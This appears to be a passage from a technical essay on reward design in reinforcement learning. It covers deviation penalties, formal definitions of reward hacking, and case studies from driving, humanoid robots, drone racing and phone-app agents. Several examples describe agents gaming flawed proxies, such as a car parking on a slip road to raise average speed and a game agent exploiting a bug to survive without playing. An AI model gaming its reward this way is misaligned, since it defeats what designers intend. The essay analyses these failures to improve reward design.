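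Training does not always search widely, because most algorithms improve a policy in small steps and a deviation penalty keeps the agent near the reference while they do so. The failures to worry about are therefore ones that look like the reference, such as stopping just short of the button or driving into an obstacle on the path. But a better algorithm can reach behaviour that earlier ones never found. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a much-studied simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel once its training improved, and scored so highly that it broke the simulator.

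It is easy to construct behaviour that is closer to the reference but worse at the task, as the button example shows, but the agent maximises the task reward minus the penalty, not closeness alone. Such behaviour scores higher only if it reduces the penalty by more than it reduces the task reward. By the bound given earlier, a small penalty weight limits the damage, provided the task reward accurately measures success at the task.

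That condition often fails. In Delavari and colleagues' survey, most of the driving papers that penalise distance from the lane centre or a planned path include no reward for arriving. With such a reward, a car that fails to arrive could in principle lose only whatever speed or progress reward it misses. The argument that an agent can stay close to the reference and still fail the task is much stronger for these rewards than for a small penalty added to a sound task reward.

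### Hacking, compromise and failure to learn

Suppose a trained car stops behind a parked van and waits, though it could have pulled out and passed. This might be reward hacking, a compromise the designer intended, or a failure to learn, and each calls for a different response.

Waiting is reward hacking if it earns a higher return than passing but the designer, after seeing both, would choose passing. It is an intended compromise if the designer would also choose waiting, perhaps because the other lane carries fast oncoming traffic. It is a failure to learn if passing earns the higher return but the agent never discovered it. The reward may then be fine, and the remedy is more training or better exploration. The simulated robot that failed to avoid obstacles because it copied its leader's movements may have been an example of this failure to learn.

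Knox and colleagues use the cost of fuel to explain the difference between a compromise and a hack. A car that accelerates gently saves fuel but takes a little longer. If both fuel and time matter to the designer, and the weights are right, this trade-off makes the drive better overall. Trading a real goal against a term meant only as guidance can't be justified this way, because the designer gains nothing from the guidance term itself. We therefore need to settle whether lane-keeping is a goal or only guidance before we can say that a car is hacking its reward.

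Knox and colleagues suggest a way to tell reward hacking from a failure to learn. The designer takes a recorded run that contains the bad behaviour, changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and calculates the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. For the car behind the van, the designer would write down a path round the van and add up the rewards, which takes no further training. Knox and colleagues also object to the term "reward hacking", because it implies that the agent is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed objective.

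### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

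Switching from one policy to the other improves the return under one reward and worsens it under the other. A tie under either reward doesn't count.

In one example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and its owner values all three equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the proxy and the owner's true reward form an unhackable pair, because no switch from one choice of rooms to another raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but gives the owner less value.

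Unhackable pairs like this become very rare once policies can act at random. The three routes across the grid show why. They take 6, 8 and 10 steps, and adding a squared nearest-point penalty with a weight of 0.1 gives totals of 7.4, 8.5 and 10. The straight route ranks first on both measures, the compromise second and the reference last, so the pair is unhackable on these three routes.

The pair becomes hackable if we add a robot that picks at random at the start, going straight 55% of the time and following the reference otherwise. This robot takes 7.8 steps on average, which beats the compromise route's 8. With the penalty included, its average is 8.57, which is worse than the compromise route's 8.5. The same thing happens at every positive penalty weight for suitable probabilities.

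Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. When the set contains every stochastic policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and small changes to a policy can shift those frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two sums rank policies identically or one is constant, some such shift raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because small variations remain possible. For a finite set of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the original reward.

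Potential-based shaping passes this test because it shifts every return by the same amount. A plain deviation penalty passes only in the special case where it leaves the entire ranking of policies unchanged, so nearly every deviation penalty is hackable by this definition.

That is little guide to how much harm to expect. On the grid, choosing the compromise over the random robot is worse by a fifth of a step. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The definition also treats the two rewards alike, so it covers cases where excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it doesn't matter if the dishwashing reward would discourage that. They suggest ignoring disagreements where the loss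 is below some small threshold, or weighting each one by how likely it is to come up in training.

Another way to make the definition more useful is to apply it to fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls it canonical but particularly strict, and applies it to only two policies: the best policy under a repaired proxy and a fixed comparison policy. For a deviation penalty, the equivalent question is whether the trained policy does the task better than the one the designer already had.

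### More capable agents

Pan and colleagues ran one of the first systematic studies of whether agents hack flawed rewards. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true reward in four simulated problems: road traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained networks of different sizes on each proxy, with the largest having between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, and measured the true reward each network earned. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks got larger. In four of those five it fell sharply, because agents above a certain size switched to a different strategy.

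One proxy rewarded the average speed of cars near a motorway junction, when the real aim was short journeys. Agents with small networks let their car merge, which slowed the traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks kept their car parked on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway didn't have to slow down, but the passengers in the parked car never reached their destination.

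Choosing a proxy that correlates with success does not reliably prevent this. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, and the agents still hacked the proxy. The correlation was lower at the end of training than near the start, though still high. Correlation was still informative, since pairs with very high correlation showed no hacking and pairs with negative correlation showed the most. But each correlation describes the runs of one policy at one time, and it may not hold for the policies that training produces later.

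Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. In *Riverraid*, the true reward was the game score, and one proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, which let them survive without playing.

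None of the nine proxies was a distance from a reference trajectory, and the agents were small by today's standards. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's looping agents and Bora's humanoid that never lifted its foot, both from 2026, show that such failures still occur with newer methods. But neither study varied the agent's capability, so the idea that stronger agents will exploit a deviation penalty more is still an extrapolation from other kinds of reward. The extrapolation is reasonable when the penalty leaves a loophole that takes skill to find. But a more skilful agent may be better at both getting round an obstacle and staying near the path, if that is the difficulty.

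### Ranking two trajectories

Designers can look for these faults without training anything. Knox and colleagues propose choosing two trajectories that people would rank with confidence and checking that the reward ranks them the same way. If $G(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory $\tau$, the reward should satisfy

$$\tau_A \text{ is worse than } \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B).$$

If people prefer the trajectory with the lower return in even one pair, the reward is flawed, and a strong preference means the flaw is serious. Agreement on one pair is much weaker evidence that the reward is sound, because the reward might rank the next pair wrongly. Seven of nine driving rewards failed this test because they gave a higher return to a car that crashed halfway than to one that stayed parked.

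The two rewards that passed also failed a stricter version, which measures how often a car can crash before staying parked has a higher expected return than driving. Suppose a crash halfway has a return of −10, staying parked −5 and a completed trip 10. Driving and staying parked then have the same expected return if a quarter of trips succeed, since $0.25 \times 10 + 0.75 \times (-10) = -5$. On 1-kilometre trips, this reward would favour driving for any car that averages more than 0.83 kilometres between crashes. The most cautious of the nine published rewards would favour driving for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.

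Their review also suggests how often driving rewards contain terms that could cause a mismatch. They judged that 13 of the 19 papers included reward shaping, and four of those 13 penalised distance from the lane centre. They left out a fifth such penalty as arguable, because it belonged to a low-level controller whose lane another program had chosen. They studied eight of the 13 closely. None of these described its shaping terms separately from its true objective, and only three reported the return their agents achieved. Without that figure, readers can't easily tell whether an agent drove badly because of its reward or because it had not learned to maximise it.

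One of the four concerns the racing-game agent mentioned earlier, which Jaritz, de Charette and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Race Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on a rally game. Its reward at each step is

$$R = v(\cos\alpha - d),$$

where $v$ is the car's speed, $\alpha$ the angle between the car and the road, and $d$ the distance from the middle of the road. They added $d$ because an earlier reward, $v\cos\alpha$, did not stop the car from sliding along the guard rail. A guard rail runs parallel to the road, so a car scraping along it still has $\cos\alpha$ close to 1. The penalty was thus a repair for an existing loophole, and it worked. In a comparison on one track, it cut collisions from 9.2 to 2.3 per kilometre. The average speed fell from 106.3 to 91.4 kilometres an hour.

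But the car also kept to the middle of the track in bends, and the ranking test shows how the reward might encourage this. Of two clean laps, one down the middle and one along a faster line that cuts the corners, anyone judging a race would prefer the second. But when the car points along the road, its reward per step is $v(1-d)$, so at an offset of 0.2 it has to go 25% faster to get the same reward as in the middle. Removing the penalty raised the average speed by only 16%, which would compensate for an average offset of at most about 0.14.

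Jaritz and colleagues also blame the network's lack of anticipation, which would make the behaviour partly a failure to learn. The discount factor may have contributed. The agent acts 30 times a second with $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward ten seconds away is multiplied by about 0.05, and the agent gains little by moving across the road early for a bend. The paper does not give the return of a good racing line, so we can't tell how much of the behaviour is due to the objective rather than a failure to learn. Jaritz and colleagues also tried penalising distance only beyond the edge of the road, which lets the car choose any line on it, but this did worst of their three penalties. They suspect that a penalty that is flat across the road gives the learning algorithm too little guidance.

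The choice of line matters as well as the penalty. Evans, Engelbrecht and Jordaan (2021), in *Reward Signal Design for Autonomous Racing*, used a reward of the same form for a simulated model car, plus a bonus for completing a lap and a penalty for crashing. On an empty track, the car lapped in 9.5 seconds when the reward used the centre line and 8.5 seconds when it used a line of minimum curvature, which cuts the corners. With obstacles on the track, the car trained on the minimum-curvature line was still faster (8.8 seconds against 9.4) but completed fewer of its laps (94.3% against 99.9%). By the ranking test, neither reward is clearly better without a decision about how to weigh lap time against crashes. Distance from the line had only a tenth of the weight given to speed along it, so the difference may come mostly from the direction in which the reward encouraged the car to drive.

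A penalty on distance from the centre line can also improve results. *Unifying F1TENTH Autonomous Racing* (Evans, Trumpp and colleagues, 2024) compared three rewards for driving simulated model cars, training three agents with each reward on each track. Agents rewarded only for progress along the centre line covered about 50% of a lap on average before crashing. Agents rewarded for speed along the track and penalised for distance from its centre reached about 70%. Agents rewarded for choosing the same actions as a conventional racing planner reached about 90%.

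The second reward also rewards speed directly, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the comparison suggests that a penalty can lower the best performance possible in principle while raising the performance an agent actually reaches, if the agent would otherwise have fallen well short. For example, a racing agent that crashes halfway round has more to gain from avoiding the walls than from perfecting its line.

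### A penalty that favours the longer route

*Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Pula, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) combines a deviation penalty with a second penalty that can work against it. The deviation penalty is the squared Euclidean distance between the agent's trajectory and one they call optimal. The second penalises "unused" actions. They illustrate both on a 5-by-5 grid, where the agent can move up, down, left, right or diagonally. The reference goes diagonally from $(1,1)$ to $(5,5)$ in four moves. The agent instead visits $(2,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(4,3)$ before reaching $(5,5)$.

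At each of those three squares, the agent is 1 unit from the reference, which gives a deviation penalty of 3. They count two moves that the agent never used, up and left, at 5 each. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is

$$0.7 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.1.$$

They don't calculate the penalty for the reference itself. The reference has no deviation, but it uses only one of the five moves, so its total penalty is $0.3 \times 20 = 6.0$. The rule therefore penalises the route they call optimal more heavily than the one they present as a mistake.

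The comparison needs some care, because the agent's last move is illegal. Going from $(4,3)$ to $(5,5)$ means moving one square in one direction and two in the other, which none of the five moves allows. The legal moves shown are one straight move and two diagonal ones, so a strict count leaves three moves unused and raises the total to 6.6. That puts the reference back in front. But if the agent finishes legally by passing through $(5,4)$, it uses three kinds of move and takes one step longer, and the total is 5.8, again below the reference. (This compares the extra step with the reference's final square.)

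| Route | Moves taken | Squared deviation | Kinds of move unused | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Agent's route, as Pula and colleagues count it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5.1 |
| Agent's route, counting only the legal moves shown | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6.6 |
| Agent's route with a legal ending | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5.8 |
| Reference as far as $(4,4)$, then two straight moves | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3.7 |

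The last row is the clearest failure of the ranking test. A route that follows the reference almost to the end and then goes round the final corner for no reason has a penalty of 3.7, far below the reference's 6.0. An agent that maximises its reward would take the extra step unless doing so reduced its task reward enough to outweigh the lower penalty. The failure comes from penalising the agent for moves it had no need to make, not from the deviation term. On its own, the deviation term would rank the reference first, because it would give the reference a penalty of zero and every other route in the table a positive one.

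Elsewhere in the paper, "unused" has a different meaning. One passage applies the penalty to actions that do not align with the optimal trajectory, and the version for one algorithm applies it to any action outside the optimal set. Under that definition, the reference has no penalty, and an agent loses reward for making extra kinds of move, whereas in the grid example it loses reward for not making them. It is unclear which definition the experiments used.

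The experiments used ManiSkill, a collection of simulated robot manipulation tasks. Pula and colleagues ran five existing learning algorithms unchanged, with the penalties, with training from both ends, and with everything together. In training from both ends, the agent practises first from states near the goal and then from states further away, so that it succeeds early.

| Algorithm | Unchanged | Penalties only | Both ends only | Penalties and both ends |
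|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 96.0% | 96.5% | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| TD-MPC2 | 90.0% | 87.9% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| PPO | 87.5% | 75.4% | 91.3% | 93.6% |
| RLPD | 80.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Diffusion Policy | 76.0% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 87.9% |

The penalties alone lowered the success rate for three of the five algorithms and raised it slightly for the other two. The largest drop was 12.1 percentage points, for PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used method). But every algorithm did best when the penalties were combined with training from both ends, with success rates 0.5 to 6.5 percentage points higher than with that training alone.

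Pula and colleagues suggest that the penalties alone hurt PPO by discouraging exploration. This is plausible, and would make the poor performance a failure to learn. An agent that starts near the goal needs less exploration, so the same penalties might then do less harm. But other explanations fit the results equally well. The deviation penalty and the unused-action penalty always appear together, so either could have caused the losses or the gains. The combined version also changes the penalties, because it measures deviation in both directions.

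Chance may account for some of the smaller differences. Pula and colleagues tested each agent on 100 episodes per environment, so a success rate near 87.5% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points in each environment. They report no error bars or repeated training runs. The drop for PPO is harder to attribute to luck in the test episodes, though a single unlucky training run could still have produced it.

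Training with each penalty separately would show which one lowers the success rate. Calculating the penalised return of the unchanged PPO agent, which succeeds more often, would show why. If its penalised return is higher than that of the agent trained with the penalties, then the latter failed to learn behaviour that scores better under its own reward. If it is lower, the penalties have made failure score higher than success.

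## When the reference itself is wrong

A designer can measure deviation sensibly, choose a careful weight and still distort the objective by choosing a bad reference. The warehouse robot's planned path might turn more tightly than its wheels allow. The path might be drivable but slow, because the planner kept 2 metres away from every shelf. It might be the fastest path in the planner's model, which left out a wet patch on the floor. Or it might pass a pillar on the left when passing on the right is just as good.

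These faults need different remedies. If the robot can't follow the path, the designer has to change the path, because no penalty weight will make it feasible. A slow path does less harm if the penalty weight is small. A path that is optimal only in a model needs a safety margin or a better model. When a path is one of several good ones, the mistake is to penalise the others.

### A motion the robot cannot perform

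The humanoid that kept both feet on the ground when it was meant to lift a leg had an infeasible reference. Bora wrote the motion by hand and kept it within every joint's limits. But a robot standing still on one foot falls over unless its centre of mass is above that foot, and in the lifted pose the centre of mass was 0.21 metres to the side.

Bora first tried seven changes to the reward, the initialisation and the exploration. Each affected the quantity it was aimed at, but the trained robot never stood on one leg. A measure of foot height reached 61–69% of its target during training, but only because random exploration in the ankle commands was tipping the foot onto its toe. The foot still carried about 360 newtons, more than half the robot's weight, and it did not rise without the exploration.

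Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of motions that the robot can perform without falling. If falling carries a large penalty, the best policy produces a motion in $\mathcal{F}$. If the rest of the reward measures only closeness to the reference $\hat\tau$, the best motion is

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau \in \mathcal{F}} D(\tau, \hat\tau),$$

where $D$ is the total deviation. This is the nearest feasible motion, and it may differ from the reference in the one respect that matters.

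Suppose an eleven-frame recording shows a person standing on a marked spot and pressing a button, and the robot's arm is 5 centimetres too short to do the same. If the robot stands on the spot, its finger stops 5 centimetres short of the button and is out of place in one frame. It can press the button by standing 5 centimetres closer, but then its feet are out of place in all eleven frames. The total deviation is 5 for the motion that misses the button and 55 for the one that presses it, so the penalty favours the miss. Doubling the penalty weight doubles both penalties and doesn't change which is lower.

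The successful motion would score highest if the reward ignored the position of the feet or included a large enough bonus for pressing the button. Changing the reward can therefore change which feasible motion scores highest, even though it cannot make an infeasible reference feasible. Such a change helps if some feasible motion does the task and the agent can find it.

Keeping both feet down may not have been the feasible motion closest to the reference for Bora's robot. The lifting hip missed its target by 59°, whereas leaning over the standing foot to lift the other would have put two joints off target by about 20° each. If squared errors in all joints counted equally, the total during the lift would have been about 800 for leaning and lifting, against about 3,500 for keeping both feet down. However, Bora describes an exponential tracking reward, which hardly distinguishes between large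 errors, and leaning onto one foot risks a fall. The robot may also have failed to discover the leaning motion.

### Repairing the motion

Bora used geometry to correct the reference. Tilting the standing leg sideways, and turning the ankle back by the same angle to keep the sole flat, moves the centre of mass by about 0.0095 metres per degree. A shift of 0.21 metres therefore needs about 22°. Bora used 20°, which is within the joint's 27° limit and leaves the centre of mass only 0.02 metres short.

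The repair was not enough on its own. A policy that had to learn the tilt from the reward held the joint between −1° and −3° when the target was −20°. Infeasibility does not explain this second failure, so the agent was probably failing to learn. Bora's solution was to add the reference directly to the commands, making the target joint angles

$$q^* = q_0 + 0.5\,a + r(t),$$

where $q_0$ is the default pose, $a$ is the policy's output and $r(t)$ is the reference motion's offset from the default pose. If the policy outputs zero, the robot plays back the reference, so the policy only has to learn corrections.

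Playing back the repaired reference with no corrections kept the foot off the ground for the whole motion, so the repaired motion was feasible in Bora's simulation. The playback did not test how well a trained policy would perform the lift when pushed, or whether the lift would work on a physical robot.

Recorded human movement can be infeasible too, because a robot's proportions and mass differ from a person's. *HuB* (2025), which trains humanoids to hold extreme balance poses, found that recording errors and differences in mass can shift the centre of mass too far during one-legged phases. Before training, the method filters references for these shifts and corrects the standing foot so it doesn't slide.

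In *Retargeting Matters*, Araújo, Ze and colleagues (2025) studied how such faults affect training. They compared ways of converting human recordings into robot motions and trained policies on the results without adjusting the reward for each one. The robots could follow most of the motions, but faults such as sliding feet and body parts passing through each other made the policies significantly less robust, particularly in fast or long sequences.

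*ReLoco* (2026) repairs converted motions in simulation. The method trains a policy to track them, runs it on a simulated robot and keeps selected runs as the new references. These are feasible at least in the simulator, because the simulated robot has already performed them. But the policy may settle on a nearby motion that doesn't achieve the original's purpose. For example, it could have turned Bora's leg lift into a reference with both feet on the ground. Someone still has to check that each selected run does what the original motion was meant to do.

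Standing on one leg is difficult even with a feasible reference. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) tested eight published general-purpose humanoid policies, and none held a single clean one-legged stance. A policy trained specifically for balance held one on 89 of 90 motions outside its training set. The paper also explains that whether a moving body can come to rest over its foot depends on its velocity as well as its centre of mass. Bora's check ignores velocity, so it is better suited to a slow leg lift than to a kick or a jump.

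### A path slower than the agent could find

A feasible reference may still be worse than a trajectory the agent could find without it. In June 2022, Song and colleagues raced a drone controlled by a learned policy against three professional pilots, two of whom had won international titles. The policy had the fastest lap. It flew a shorter path than the pilots and passed closer to the edges of the gates.

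If the designers had used a champion's flight as the reference, a deviation penalty would have favoured the longer path. That path may still have been a good choice for the pilots. The learned policy could safely leave smaller margins because it received its position from a very accurate motion-capture system and reacted with less delay. A demonstration reflects the demonstrator's senses and reflexes, so even one that is the best possible for the demonstrator can be poor for a learner with different abilities.

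A small penalty weight limits the loss from such a reference, by the bound given earlier, and some training methods tolerate suboptimal demonstrations. A designer can also compare the reference's task reward with that of an agent trained without the penalty. If the agent gets a higher reward, the reference is suboptimal. A lower reward doesn't show that the reference is good, because the agent may not have learned enough.

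### A trajectory that is optimal only in the model

Song and colleagues' 2023 paper compares three objectives for drone racing, where a drone has to fly through a series of gates as quickly as possible. In trajectory tracking, a planner takes hours to compute the fastest trajectory for a mathematical model of the drone, and a controller then follows it by comparing the drone's state at each moment with the state planned for that moment. Contouring control needs only a path and leaves the timing free. Model predictive control optimised both objectives.

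The third objective, gate progress, has no reference trajectory. Reinforcement learning trained a policy with the reward

$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1} \rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k \rVert - 0.01\,\lVert \omega_k \rVert,$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ is the drone's position and $\omega_k$ is its rate of rotation. The drone gains reward by getting closer to the next gate. It also loses 10 for a collision and gains 10 for finishing.

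They tested the controllers on the simple model used for planning and training, on a more realistic model of the drone's aerodynamics, and on a physical drone. In simulation, each controller started from 50 random positions and ran with a 40-millisecond delay. They also varied the drone's thrust and drag in the tests on the simple model.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Gate progress |
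|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% success | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic model | no lap time, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Physical drone | no lap time, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Tracking had the fastest average lap on the simple model, as expected, because the planner had computed the fastest trajectory for that model. But more than half of its flights failed even there. The fastest trajectory always uses all the available power, so a drone that falls behind has no spare power to catch up. The reference state keeps moving, and following it can pull the drone across a corner or into a gate.

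The physical drone crashed immediately after launch when it tried to track the trajectory. An earlier team had achieved a 100% success rate with tracking by planning for less thrust than the drone could produce, but each lap took 6.12 seconds. A reference that leaves some thrust in reserve can therefore work on real hardware, but the drone flies more slowly.

The table alone does not show that the objective caused the difference, because the gate-progress policy also came from a different optimisation method. Song and colleagues therefore used the same reinforcement learning algorithm to train one policy to track the trajectory and another to make gate progress. They did not randomise the physics during training, so neither policy was trained on a range of drones.

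Both policies flew well on the simple model. On the realistic one, the tracking policy failed, while the gate-progress policy passed every gate and kept its lap times low. This is strong evidence that the objective mattered, at least on this track. Reinforcement learning was the less accurate method at tracking, so better optimisation of the same objective could not explain the gate-progress policy's success.

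Gate progress is also a proxy, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Over a completed lap, the rewards for approaching the gates add up to nearly the same total whether the drone flies fast or slowly, so the incentive to hurry has to come mainly from discounting or a limit on episode length. The objective works because it doesn't specify the route or the schedule, and getting closer to the next gate is usually useful.

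Later work has narrowed the gap. *MPCC++* (2024) keeps contouring control's reference path but adds automatic tuning, a learned correction to the drone's model, and constraints that prevent the drone from hitting the gates. Its lap times matched those of the best reinforcement learning policy, and it succeeded in every real-world test. The reference path therefore did not prevent fast, reliable flight once the controller had a better model and explicit safety limits.

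In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) compared all three objectives using the same controller. At each step, the controller simulates thousands of random variations on its current plan and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. They report the following total flight times for contouring and gate progress. Tracking has no separate time because the reference sets its schedule.

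| Course | Reference's planned time | Contouring | Gate progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated circle | 7.29 s | 7.14 s | 7.47 s |
| Simulated figure of eight | 10.72 s | 10.26 s | 11.16 s |
| Simulated "Split-S" track | 16.52 s | 17.43 s | 17.16 s |
| Physical drone on a small circle | 6.33 s | 7.13 s | 6.56 s |

Contouring was faster on two of the three simulated tracks, and gate progress was faster on the third and in the real flight, so neither objective is clearly better on these results. The optimisation method mattered at least as much as the choice of objective, since a conventional solver using the contouring objective flew the physical course in 5.84 seconds.

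Some of the contouring flights beat the reference's supposedly optimal time. A likely reason is that the drone did not have to pass exactly through each waypoint, so the reference was optimal for a slightly different problem. In the simulations, the drone typically missed waypoints by 0.4 to 0.5 metres. The simulations used the same drone model throughout, so they did not test the mismatch that had caused tracking to fail in 2023.

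### One good route among several

A recorded drive can be safe, quick and physically feasible and still be a poor standard for judging other drives. Researchers often score a driving model's plan by its average distance from the path the recorded vehicle took next. The rewards used to train some driving models, including *OpenREAD*, make a similar comparison.

Suppose a box is in the road, and half of all good drivers pass 2 metres to its left and half 2 metres to its right. A plan that passes on the left matches half of the recordings exactly and is 4 metres from the rest as it passes the box, so its average distance there is 2 metres. A plan that drives straight into the box is 2 metres from every recording, so it has the same average. If the penalty is the squared distance, hitting the box scores better than passing on either side, with an average penalty of 4 instead of 8.

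*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the self-driving car company Waymo, addresses this problem. It contains 4,021 20-second driving segments, chosen for rare situations such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control. For each scored situation, trained raters choose three possible five-second paths and rate them from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and usually deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency.

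The rater feedback score compares a model's plan with these three paths at 3 and 5 seconds. Around each path is a region within which the plan gets the path's full rating $s$. At speeds of at least 11 metres per second (about 40 km/h), the region extends 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the path at 3 seconds, and 1.8 and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. It shrinks to half that size at very low speeds. Outside it, the score becomes

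$$s \times 0.1^{\,\delta - 1},$$

where $\delta$ is the larger of the two errors, sideways and lengthways, after each is divided by its limit. The benchmark takes the best score over the three paths at each time, averages the two times, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

Suppose a plan runs 1.5 metres to the side of a path rated 10, and the other two paths are far away. At 3 seconds the plan is outside the region and scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.5}$, or about 3.2. At 5 seconds it is inside the wider region and scores 10. Its final score is about 6.6. A plan that passes the box on the other side can get full marks if a rater has approved that route.

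Across 19 submissions, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between the rater score and a model's average distance from the recorded drive. WayNet had one of the smallest average distances but a much lower rater score than most. HMVLM had a larger average distance than many models but one of the best rater scores, at 7.736. The model closest to the recorded drive was not the one the raters scored highest.

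They also argue that reinforcement learning works better with the rater score as its reward. Poutine, trained on that score, reached 7.986, while AutoVLA, trained to reduce average distance, reached 7.556. This comparison is weaker because the two models also differed in their training data and the written reasoning they learned from. HMVLM beat AutoVLA without any reinforcement learning. A fair test would train the same model separately on each reward, as Song and colleagues did with their drones.

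The rater score still measures distance from references, although it now uses three rated ones. A sensible plan that no rater considered can get the minimum score of 4, the same as a plan that turns right when every rated path turns left. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 also scores 4, because the score cannot go lower. The benchmark also does not execute the plans, so it cannot be used to test whether a car would recover from a small mistake.

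Another benchmark, NAVSIM, uses a simplified simulation to score progress, comfort and the risk of collision. Xu and colleagues point out that this requires the positions and future movements of other road users, which are hard to label for something like a flock of birds. NAVSIM also heavily penalises leaving the road, which may be the right thing to do in an emergency. The rater score was still in use in October 2026, when *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) listed published results on the hidden test set, including scores of 7.84 and 7.856 for two methods.

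### Software agents graded step by step

Agents that operate phones and computers face the same problem. A user can often reach a setting through a menu or a search box, but a test may contain a recording of only one route. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) describes the usual offline test, which shows the agent each screen from a recording and compares its chosen action with the recorded one.

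*BacktrackAgent* (2025) illustrates how much matching a recording can differ from completing the task. In its example, an agent completes all three tasks, but only one of its action sequences matches the recording if the test checks where the agent clicked, and none match if the test also checks the text involved.

*UItron* (2025) gives results for a larger set of tasks in Chinese phone apps. The offline test had 109 tasks and required every action to match the recording. The online test let agents choose their own route through 86 of the tasks that could run reliably, and a language model judged whether they had succeeded.

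| Agent | Every action matched the recording | Completed the task online |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

The row for UI-TARS is the most informative, because the UItron agents had extra reinforcement learning before the online test. UI-TARS matched 77.4% of individual actions, and the tasks had five steps on average. If mismatches were independent, it would match all five about 28% of the time, close to the measured 29.3%. A single different action fails the whole task offline, even if the action is valid or the agent could have corrected it later.

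Because the agents could also recover from real mistakes, the gap does not measure how often they found valid alternative routes. The online test left out 23 tasks and relied on a language model's judgement. Still, the results suggest that exact matching can substantially underestimate what an agent can do.

Several changes can make such tests fairer. *A Survey on (M)LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2025) describes tests that allow extra steps between the recorded ones, and others that check only for states every solution must pass through. *ElderBench* (2026) collects several successful recordings of each task and merges matching screens into a graph, so an agent can take any recorded route to the end. An agent that takes a valid route nobody recorded still fails.

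Checking only the result can also exclude valid solutions if the check assumes a particular method. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reviewed an agent's runs on a widely used set of desktop tasks and found no false successes but some false failures, including a task that the agent had completed with typed commands instead of the graphical interface.

Training an agent by step matching can penalise valid alternatives as well as undercount them. *GUI-Libra* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied this with agents for phones and websites. The main part of the reward is 1 if the agent chooses the recorded action and 0 otherwise. A match is reliable evidence that the action is valid, but a mismatch could be a mistake or another good choice.

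They prove a lower bound on the agent's probability of completing a task:

$$J \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

Here $H$ is the maximum number of steps, $M$ is the average probability of choosing the recorded action, and $\eta$ is the average probability of choosing a different valid one. $C$ measures how much more often some situation occurs when the agent acts than in the recordings. The bound assumes that a task fails only if the agent takes an invalid action, and that the agent never reaches a situation absent from the recordings.

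Suppose $H = 10$ and $C = 1$, and two agents each match the recording 60% of the time. If the first agent chooses another valid action 39% of the time, the bound guarantees at least 90% success. If all of the second agent's mismatches are mistakes, the bound is −3 and guarantees nothing. Both agents get the same matching score because it does not measure $\eta$.

Yang and colleagues addressed this by penalising the agent for moving its action probabilities too far from those it had before reinforcement learning. This keeps the agent near a reference policy instead of a particular trajectory. Training reward rose about equally with and without the penalty, but without it, performance on offline and online tests declined during training. Across saved versions of the agents, the correlation between the matching score and online success was 0.63 without the penalty and 0.89 with it.

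The benefit for the final agent was less certain. Without the penalty, a small agent completed 21.7% of the tasks on AndroidWorld, an online phone benchmark. With a penalty weight of 0.001, it completed 25.2%, a difference of about four tasks out of just over 100. With a weight of 0.05, the success rate fell to 20.0%, so staying too close to the earlier policy also seems to hurt performance.

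## When staying close to the reference is wanted

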